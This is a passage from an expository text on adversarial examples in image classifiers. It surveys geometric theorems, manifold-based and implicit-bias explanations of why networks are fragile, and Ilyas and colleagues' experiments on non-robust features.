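where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It makes no errors exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data the network reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. With a million training points, more than half of the coefficients were outside the range, yet it still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. On a typical input, the coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker looks for an input that puts its weight on the wrong ones.

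*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* shows another way to solve the task.

The method in that 2018 paper uses the distances between points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always close to r√2 apart, so points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and points on the outer sphere about 1.84. If we link every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41, the inner points form one dense cluster and the outer points stay isolated. A small perturbation hardly changes this pattern, and a classifier built on it is robust where standard networks are not. Errors on the spheres are therefore avoidable, although high dimension makes even rare ones dangerous.

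### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues went further and removed the need for errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate their theorem with its conditions. The inputs lie in the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier gives class i less than half of the cube's volume, which almost any classifier with several classes does. The images of class i have a probability density that nowhere exceeds a number U. A random image of class i is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

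1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

If the class were distributed evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a distance of ε = 1 would be enough to reach an error for more than 99.3% of images. A change of that size, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, alters each pixel value by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the 256-level scale.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument to attackers who want a particular wrong label. If the target class fills at least a fraction V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). For a class with a thousandth of the volume, this bound is about 1.5, however many pixels the image has. Under the theorem's conditions, nearly every image is therefore close to every class with a sizeable volume.

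The strength of the guarantee depends on U. A class spread evenly over the cube would consist of noise, whereas photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of it. Their density there has to be enormous for the total probability to be 1, which makes U large. If U is large enough, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

### Do photographs concentrate enough?

Gilmer and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the digits but is far from the rest, and found one by cutting the data with a plane perpendicular to its direction of greatest variation. The average distance from a digit to that set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. Given the geometry of MNIST, a classifier with a similar error rate could therefore keep its errors about five times as far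 away. When the plane was instead perpendicular to a direction of little variation, the set contained only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance to it was just 0.084. The error rate alone therefore does not determine the distance to errors on real data, because the direction in which the boundary cuts also matters, as in the tilted-boundary account.

Mahloujifar and colleagues, and later other groups, measured the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10 more generally. They estimated the concentration function, which is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than ε from a set holding at least half of it. If this share falls quickly as ε grows, errors must be close to most images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object that these measurements cover only small images and do not compare the same pictures at increasing resolutions.

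They made their own measurements on pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and the output of ten image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box around its images, with its sides aligned to the main directions of variation, then wrote the volume as exp(−λn) and estimated λ. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the volume shrinks even faster than exponentially in n. A λ of 0.80 already greatly weakens the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which then gives a positive probability only when the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π, or 0.25. That is a typical change of half the full brightness range, while the attacks in the same study needed mean squared changes of around 0.0001 or less.

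The estimate of λ is rough. The seed and food collections had only a few hundred original pictures per class, which the study expanded to at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. A box around these altered copies may be smaller than one around 30,000 different photographs. But λ would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the theorem to apply to perturbations of the usual size.

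Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to an exponentially small volume. Small volume alone is not enough, and their sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally impossible to check for real images.

Human vision provides a simpler test. If the distribution of photographs forced every classifier to make such errors, people would make them too, but the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Other perturbations might, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system to search for them. The comparison still shows that the particular errors networks make are avoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical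 adversarial examples by itself.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

Larger images may still be easier to attack, even though the theorems do not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced their high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate models at each size. They combined four architectures with four treatments (ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and denoising of the input), for a total of 192 models across the three collections. For each model, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

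From the smallest size to the largest, the required change for the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures, 15 on the seeds and more than 20 on the generated images. Producing a chosen wrong label required two to four times the mean squared change, averaged over target labels, and was possible for every pair of labels.

"Easier" here means a smaller change per pixel. The largest images have 39 times as many pixel values as the smallest, so the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the total L2 distance had stayed the same. It fell by less in every collection, so the total distance grew, by a factor of between about 1.3 and 2.6. The distance for these photographs grew more slowly with resolution than in the earlier experiment with enlarged 3s and 7s, where the change per pixel stayed constant and the distance grew in proportion to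 √n.

The experiment doesn't show whether geometry or the network causes the trend. The usual starting weights produce input gradients that grow with √n, and such gradients would also make larger images easier to attack per pixel. Higher resolution also adds fine detail that a network may come to depend on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the space, the structure of the data or the properties of networks.

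### The region that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues focus on the regions a network creates rather than on the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesize that this set spreads in so many directions that every image lies close to it.

Their samples come from the search mentioned earlier, which starts from uniform random noise and stops once confidence passes 90%. To estimate a dimension they computed the variance of the samples along each of their main directions, λ₁ to λ_D, and combined these into the participation ratio:

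(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, is 3 when there are three equal variances and no others. It is 1.04 when one variance is 1 and two are 0.01, because almost all of the variation runs in one direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural photographs of a class. Another estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs.

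CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that matched descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, a string of random letters. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for the real descriptions, and they could not distinguish this from the ratio for the random letters. The size of the region evidently does not depend on whether the text has a meaning. However, they required a match score of 0.6, and real photographs usually score only about 0.3 against simple descriptions, so the region they sampled excludes most of the photographs that CLIP recognises in ordinary use.

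### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that.

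For CIFAR-10 and a small d, the squared distance is about 510, nearly the same as between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues put it at about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid whose volume roughly matches their estimate for the standard network. The formula still gives about 470 for a full-dimensional ball of radius 1, so the region must be large as well as high-dimensional for the distance to be short. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while attacks on CIFAR-10 usually stay within 0.5. The toy model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but it does not predict perturbations too small to see.

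The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and the search travelled further from its starting noise to reach them. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. The correlation is imperfect. One network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as that of a network with no robustness.

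### What starting from noise does to the estimate

The search stops at the first image that passes the confidence threshold. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to reach that point, so each sample stays close to its starting noise, and the samples vary in nearly the same way as the noise. A million images of uniform noise alone would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 is therefore to be expected from a network that is easy to fool, whatever the overall shape of its class regions.

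The same search started from photographs would also stop almost at once, and its samples should have a participation ratio close to that of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs for the class "truck" to compare distances. The distances from photographs correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports using noise to measure how far away a region is, but it does not show that noise gives the right dimension.

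Strictly, every region of images above the 90% confidence threshold has the full 3,072 dimensions, in a robust network or an ordinary one. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if one image passes the threshold, all sufficiently similar images pass it too. The participation ratio measures how widely the sampled images spread rather than the region's dimension, and the spread depends on the starting points and the path of the search.

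The link between dimension and distance is therefore partly a product of the method. After a short search, the samples keep the variety of the original noise and the estimated dimension is high, but a longer search can replace that variety with patterns the network requires, which lowers the estimate. The low estimates for robust networks are more informative because the search had to replace most of the original noise. However, the 90% confidence threshold excludes many real photographs for robust networks, which are only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are usually at least 95% confident.

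An ordinary network's region for "cat" passes close to almost any image, including noise. This is nearly the same as saying that the network has adversarial examples for the label "cat", and it doesn't explain why training produces such a region. Salvatore and colleagues propose that lowering the region's dimension is necessary for robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower it, so the correlation doesn't show whether lower dimension causes robustness or results from it.

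## Why training produces fragile classifiers when robust ones exist

A robust decision rule exists for the concentric spheres, and human vision suggests that one exists for photographs too, yet ordinary training usually finds a fragile one. Many settings of the weights, robust and fragile alike, fit the training images equally well, so which one training finds must depend on where the weights start and how gradient descent changes them.

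### The dimpled manifold

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training images. If those images lie near a thin surface in pixel space, called the data manifold, the network's behavior away from that surface does not affect the loss. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) base their account of training on this fact in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In one of their examples, the data form a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard. The network they trained produced a decision boundary that lies almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dips below the red clusters and bumps above the blue ones, instead of the vertical walls one might expect between clusters.

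*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* proposes that training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. A fast "clinging" phase brings the boundary close to the data manifold, and a slower "dimpling" phase pushes it to the correct side of each training example. If the classifier's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, a gentle bend in the boundary is enough to correct a label, whereas a boundary that crossed the manifold at a right angle would need sharp turns.

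A short step off the manifold is then enough to make a photograph of a cat adversarial. The step crosses the boundary into a vast region of images that the network labels "guacamole" although they look nothing like it. It looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to every natural difference between images. On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the boundary. Deeper dimples require sharper bends, which would explain the loss of accuracy on clean images. They also make a path along the manifold shorter relative to a path off it, which would explain why the perturbations that fool robust models look more meaningful.

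### A worked example with data on a line

A two-dimensional case shows where the steep slope can come from. Four training points lie on the line x₂ = 0, at x₁ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with labels +, −, + and −. The classifier's score is

f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + c·x₂

Training can adjust both the curve g and the number c, which starts at a random value, say 5. The gradient of the loss with respect to c is

∂J/∂c = (∂J/∂f)·x₂

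and this is zero at every training point because x₂ is zero there. Training therefore shapes g until it equals +1, −1, +1 and −1 at the four points, and c stays at 5. The boundary is the curve x₂ = −g(x₁)/5, which passes 0.2 below each positive point and 0.2 above each negative one, so it is a dimpled boundary. Moving the point (1, 0) down by slightly more than 0.2 changes its label, although the nearest training point of the other class is at distance 1. If c had started at 0.5, the boundary would pass 2 below that point, and the nearest error would be about 0.5 away, roughly halfway to the neighbouring point.

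An image has thousands of unused directions. If the score has a random slope of typical size c in each of ℓ such directions, an attacker who combines them all gets a slope of about c√ℓ. For example, slopes of typical size 0.05 in 10,000 directions are about as damaging as a single slope of 5.

### Starting weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for real networks. Their inputs have d coordinates and lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units with standard random starting weights, and training adjusts only that layer. Each update to a unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component in the unused directions, and the starting weights survive there unchanged.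 At any input in the subspace that switches on k of the m units, the slope of the output in the unused directions is then, with high probability, at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

For example, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values. If the other 2,974 directions were completely unused and half of the units were active, the slope would be at least 0.49. If that slope persisted, cancelling an output of 1 would take a change with an L2 length of about 2, compared with about 55 for an input whose coordinates are around 1 in size.

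A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label flips, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that flips it. The perturbation is a sum of the parts of the weights that training left unchanged, with signs chosen to push the output the wrong way, and the same direction works for every input in the subspace. The proof needs the number of unused directions, ℓ, to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which is tens of thousands even for a hidden layer of 100 units. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the proof technique.

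The mechanism suggests two remedies, and both worked in tests. Smaller starting weights reduce the slope in proportion, and an L2 penalty shrinks the unused components a little at every step. In the example on the line, a reduction of 0.1% per step would bring c from 5 down to 0.5 in about 2,300 steps. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 directions, smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance to the nearest error, both for unrestricted attacks and for attacks confined to the unused directions, but made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the starting weights changed. However, the projection removed all variation in the unused directions. Real photographs vary slightly in nearly every direction, so training does act on those weights, though weakly.

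The theorem also differs from the dimpled-manifold account in how it explains the steep perpendicular slope. Shamir and colleagues think that networks develop the slope because it makes training easier, but in the theorem the slope exists before training, and training does not remove it.

### Are the perturbations really perpendicular?

To test their model on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. They split the adversarial perturbations of each image into a part along the estimated manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They also ran attacks that could change an image only along the estimated manifold or only perpendicular to it.

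Almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with few dimensions, so the results should be compared with what random directions would give. For an image with n pixel values and a manifold with k dimensions, a random perturbation is about √(n/k) times as long as its component along the manifold. If a network is nearly linear around the image and its gradient points in a random direction, an attack confined to the manifold should also have to move the image about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted attack.

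| Data set | Random direction, √(n/k) | Perturbation length relative to its part along the manifold | Distance for an attack along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

CIFAR-10 was the only data set on which the perturbations avoided the manifold more than a random direction would. The part of the perturbation along the manifold contributed only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the logits on the three data sets, but a random gradient would give k/n, which is about 2%, 4% and 2%. The measurements are therefore consistent with a network that treats manifold directions like any others, and do not establish that training favours the perpendicular ones.

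The estimate of the manifold is also coarse. CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions, more than 25 times the distance to an adversarial example. As for the two phases, Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. The early fall is consistent with the boundary clinging to the manifold, but the distance was already small before training, and we can't tell from distance alone whether the boundary has dimples.

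Adversarial examples also occur on the manifold, as they did on the concentric spheres, where each point has only one perpendicular direction. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it, and concludes that leaving the manifold may not fully explain adversarial examples. This manifold is also an estimate, produced in part by a generative model.

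Stutz and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by using data from a known generative process. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports that most adversarial examples in their experiment left the manifold, and that robustness along the manifold seemed to go together with accuracy on new data. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard errors on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors. Defenders of the dimpled manifold model could answer that it then needs to explain only the errors off the manifold.

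Shamir and colleagues also explain why networks can learn from adversarial examples with wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance e below each cat and e above each guacamole. The attack moves cats down by 2e and guacamoles up by 2e. To fit the wrong labels, a second network's boundary must pass above the displaced cats and below the displaced guacamoles. If it again keeps a distance of e, it coincides with the first network's boundary, and the second network labels the original photographs correctly. But a flat boundary at the height of the original photographs would fit the same training images and leave every original photograph exactly on the boundary. The explanation therefore works only if the second boundary follows the displaced images closely.

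Shamir and colleagues list transfer as their main open problem and hope that the shared shape of the manifold will help to solve it. The theorem about unused directions does not explain transfer, because its perturbation depends on one network's random starting weights, as do the perturbations for untrained networks.

### Small weights against robustness

A different mechanism could make networks fragile even in directions that the data do use. With the usual loss, training never quite finishes. After every training example has the right label, larger weights still lower the loss, so the weights keep growing while their proportions settle down. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where they settle. For simple ReLU networks and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the proportions approach a solution of

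minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, and each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The limit always meets the problem's first-order conditions, but it need not be the best solution. This tendency is an example of implicit bias, a preference that comes from the training method and isn't written into the loss.

Researchers call this "margin maximisation", where the margin is the score relative to the size of the weights, not the distance from an input to the boundary. For a linear classifier, the two are equivalent when distance is measured in L2. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that they can conflict for a network with a hidden layer.

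In their simplest example there are d training points in d dimensions. Point i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first half of the points are positive and the second half negative. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per point, both give every point a score of exactly +1 or −1:

- In the robust network, unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Its input is 1 at its own point and −1 at all others, so it stays off unless an input moves at least √d/2 towards it. No smaller perturbation can flip a label.
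- In the fragile network, unit j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. Its input is 1 at its own point and exactly 0 at all others, so any small push in its direction switches it on.

An attacker can make the fragile network misclassify a positive point by adding 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to negative points. Each negative unit then outputs 4/d, and together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.8, in any dimension. With d = 10,000, the robust network tolerates changes of length up to 50. But the squares of its weights and biases sum to 20,004, compared with 10,001 for the fragile network, because the sum includes the biases that keep its units off.

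The general theorem covers any training points of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, as long as there are not too many of them. For such points, there is a network that tolerates perturbations proportional to √d. But if each class has a fixed share of the m training points, every network that gradient flow can approach can be fooled by a perturbation no longer than a constant times √(d/m). When m is proportional to d, this bound stays fixed as d grows. The result holds for any network width and any starting weights.

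Vardi and colleagues ran experiments in up to d = 1,000 dimensions with d^1.5 training points, more than the theorem allows. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the classification of every point whose score was close to the minimum, which was at least 92% of the training points. However, the experiments are far from ordinary practice, because the labels were random, leaving no pattern to learn, and training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

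### Clusters, and fragile networks that generalise

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate points with clusters, which gives a network something to learn and allows robustness to be measured on new examples. Each of the k clusters has one label and a centre μⱼ of length √d. The centres are nearly perpendicular, so the clusters are on the order of √d apart. A network with one unit per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and a bias of −2, classifies new examples correctly and tolerates any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

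Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow approaches a different network, which also classifies new examples correctly. But if both labels have a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's classification of almost all these examples. The gap in robustness between the two networks therefore grows like √k.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. On an example from one cluster, only that cluster's term contributes much to the score, which is about 1. But changes along any of the k centres affect the score, so an attacker can combine changes along all of them. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network, though nonlinear, has the same weakness. The robust network avoids it by keeping the other k − 1 units switched off.

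This account does explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The perturbation is a sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, so it depends on the distribution of the data and not on the training set or starting weights. The same perturbation therefore fools networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters.

Under this account, unlike the one about unused directions, smaller starting weights should not cure the fragility. In the limit of long training, each unit's weights are a combination of training inputs, so the leftover starting weights become negligible and the perturbation lies within the span of the data. The three-layer experiment fits this distinction, since smaller starting weights hardly affected attacks within the data subspace. One network could have both kinds of fragility.

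The conditions on the clusters are strict. In the d = 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, the assumptions do not allow even one cluster with a spread of 1 in every direction. If the clusters are very tight, with a spread of 1/√d, and their centres are exactly perpendicular, the assumptions allow about 300. The bias towards fragility is also not universal. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper entitled "Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs". A GMM is a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. If this result and the fragility result are both correct, they must differ in the kind of network or in the conditions on the data.

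Linear classifiers are also an exception. For them, small weights correspond to a wide L2 margin, so ordinary training can already lead to a robust solution. The robust solution is different under L∞ attacks, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that adversarial training of logistic regression moves towards the direction with the greatest robust margin.

### Weak patterns that training learns first

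Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, followed the learning process itself instead of its limit. In their data model an image consists of patches. Each class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, and every patch contains one of them plus random noise:

patch = α·u + noise, or patch = β·v + noise

The robust feature u is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature v is about as weak as the noise but appears in most patches. An attacker who can change each value by ε can erase v and insert the non-robust feature of another class, but can only weaken u.

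Their network applies the same filters to every patch, and its units respond to small inputs with roughly the cube of the input. Let A be the strength with which a filter has learned u, and B the strength for v. Early in training they grow at rates proportional to

A²·(sum of α³ over robust patches) and B²·(sum of β³ over non-robust patches)

In Li and Li's simulation, an image has one robust patch with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so v has the advantage. Because the rates also contain A² and B², growth accelerates and a small lead becomes a large one. If A and B start equal and follow these rates exactly, A has only slightly more than doubled by the time B becomes very large. The network then classifies the training images confidently, so the gradient of the loss almost vanishes and u stays mostly unlearned. Li and Li prove that the resulting network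 is accurate on new images and that a perturbation made from the v features fools it on nearly all of them. The perturbation does not depend on the trained network, so it should transfer to other networks.

Adversarial training starts the same way, but once the network responds strongly to v, the attack cancels v and B stops growing. With ε = 1.2, the attack can completely remove a feature of strength 1 but can only reduce a feature of strength 2 to 0.8. A's growth rate falls to about 6% of its former value, but A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, the change came at around epoch 150 of 1,000. Until then, accuracy on clean images was perfect and robust accuracy was zero. Robust accuracy rose afterwards.

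The result depends heavily on the assumed balance between the two sums. With α = 3, the robust sum would be 27, and ordinary training should learn the robust feature first. Li and Li tested the order of learning on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but they did not test this inequality. They built one version of each data set from the internal representation of an ordinarily trained network and another from that of a robust network. Networks in ordinary training became better at classifying the first version, and adversarial training shifted the balance towards the second. The test is partly circular, because networks trained in the same way may share a representation even if it does not consist of dense, weak patterns.

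### Too little data or too little computation

Two rival explanations would make the training method less important. The first, which Schmidt and colleagues argued for in 2018, is that robust generalisation requires more data than ordinary generalisation. Suppose two classes in 10,000 dimensions have centres at +1 and −1 in every coordinate, with noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier that uses a single positive training example as its weights typically gets more than 99.9% of new inputs right, because the noise in the 10,000 weights largely averages out. But an attacker can exploit the errors in all the weights at once. Changing each coordinate by about 0.25 is enough to bring the average score to zero, whereas a classifier that knows the true centres would require a change of 1.0. If the weights are instead the average of 25 examples, the required change rises to about 0.86.

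In the same year, Bubeck and colleagues proposed that the obstacle can be computational. Even when a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, there may be no efficient algorithm for finding it.

These explanations can be tested by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. If a shortage of data is the cause, ordinary training should become robust as the training set grows, as it did for the ellipsoid network on the concentric spheres. If implicit bias is the cause, more data should not help, but a different training method on the same data should. Frei and colleagues' clusters are an example of the second case. Their theorem holds for training sets as large as any fixed power of d, once d is large enough. When the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example tolerates perturbations of order √d. This method also takes little computation,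 so neither data nor computation is the obstacle. In Li and Li's model, adversarial training also succeeds efficiently without extra examples.

We don't yet know whether the computational explanation holds for photographs. Finding an efficient method that reached human-like robustness would refute it, but the failure to find one so far does not confirm it. Even with extra synthetic training pictures, the leading CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of test images under attack. The model may need more data, a better training method, or both. A cleaner test would be to train networks on increasing amounts of data, with and without adversarial training, and compare how their robust accuracy grows.

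## Predictive patterns that people do not see

Most of the explanations so far treat fragility as a defect, in which the network has learned a poor rule or kept part of its random start. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a fragile network has learned something correct. On this account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label in new photographs as well as old ones. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns alongside the shapes and colours that people use, because its training doesn't favour ears and a tail over anything else that predicts the label. When an attacker reverses the faint patterns and leaves the ears alone, the network changes its answer, but a person sees no reason for the change because they never noticed the patterns.

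### Useful features and robust features

The paper's definitions cover a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images and their labels. This is the feature's correlation with the label, so it can't exceed 1. The feature is γ-robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

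E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero, but its average under attack is negative. For a linear feature f(x) = a·x/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the robust usefulness under an L2 limit of ε:

E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖₂/σ

The penalty is large when the data hardly vary along the direction a. Suppose an image consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂. They average 1 and 0.1 in the positive class and −1 and −0.1 in the negative class, with noise of standard deviation 1 in x₁ and 0.05 in x₂. If the attacker may move the image by 0.25, the two features compare as follows.

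| Measurement | Accuracy when used alone | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 84.1% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| x₂ | 97.7% | 0.89 | −1.34 |

The attacker can reverse the better predictor for nearly every image. For bell-shaped classes like these, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by the variance of its noise, which gives the score x₁ + 40·x₂. This classifier gets 98.7% of new examples right, but its boundary passes only 0.125 from each class average. The boundary is tilted like the ones Tanay and Griffin described, but here the tilt improves accuracy, so more training data would not remove it.

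Ilyas and colleagues proved what adversarial training does in this setting, for small limits and a slightly simplified attacker. It leaves the class averages alone and replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's limit grows. With λ = 10, the weights on x₁ and x₂ in the example become almost equal. The boundary moves out to 0.77 from each class average and accuracy falls to 86.4%. The gradient turns as well, from 83° away from the line joining the class averages to 40° away. The example thus reproduces two of the facts about real networks, the accuracy cost of adversarial training and the more readable gradients of robust models.

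Goh demonstrated a weakness in the definition on the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He took the data's main directions of variation as features and found none that was both useful and non-robust. The fine-grained directions were less robust but also less useful. He could build a useful, non-robust feature by adding up many fragile directions with the right signs, much like the dense, weak pattern in Li and Li's model. But he could also build one by mixing a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. This mixture counts as non-robust only because an attacker can change its useless part. Shamir and colleagues similarly complain that the theory leaves unclear what makes some features more robust than others.

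### Rebuilding the training set without them

If non-robust features in the data cause the fragility, then a training set without them should produce a robust network even under ordinary training. Nobody can delete such features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They treated the outputs of its last hidden layer, g(x), as the complete list of features that it uses. For each training image x they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to minimise

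‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

The resulting image x_r produces nearly the same features as x in the robust network, and it receives the label of x. Everything in x_r that the robust network ignores should come from the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

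| Training set and method | Clean images | Attacked, L2 limit 0.25 | Attacked, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust filter, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary filter, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two rows came only from the images. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two points, and networks of other designs gave the same results. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later replied to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They concluded that no ingredient of ordinary training, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture, produces fragile networks from every data set. This is compatible with the theorems on implicit bias, which also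 hold only for data of a particular kind.

The new network still has less than a third of the robust accuracy of its source at the 0.5 limit, probably in part because the rebuilt images look odd. At the 0.25 limit, one such network had a robust accuracy of 77% on its training images and 62% on new images rebuilt in the same way, but only 48% on ordinary test images.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

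The experiment that attracted most attention turns the filter around and tries to keep only the non-robust features.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class that does not depend on what the network sees in the image.
3. Perturb the image, within an L2 distance of 0.5, until the network gives it the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class and discard the true label.
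5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class in two ways. In the random version, they picked it uniformly at random for each image. In the shifted version, they used the next class on the CIFAR-10 list, so the target was "deer" for every cat and "frog" for every dog. They repeated both versions on a form of ImageNet with nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, and limited the change to each image to an L2 size of 3.

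| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-group ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

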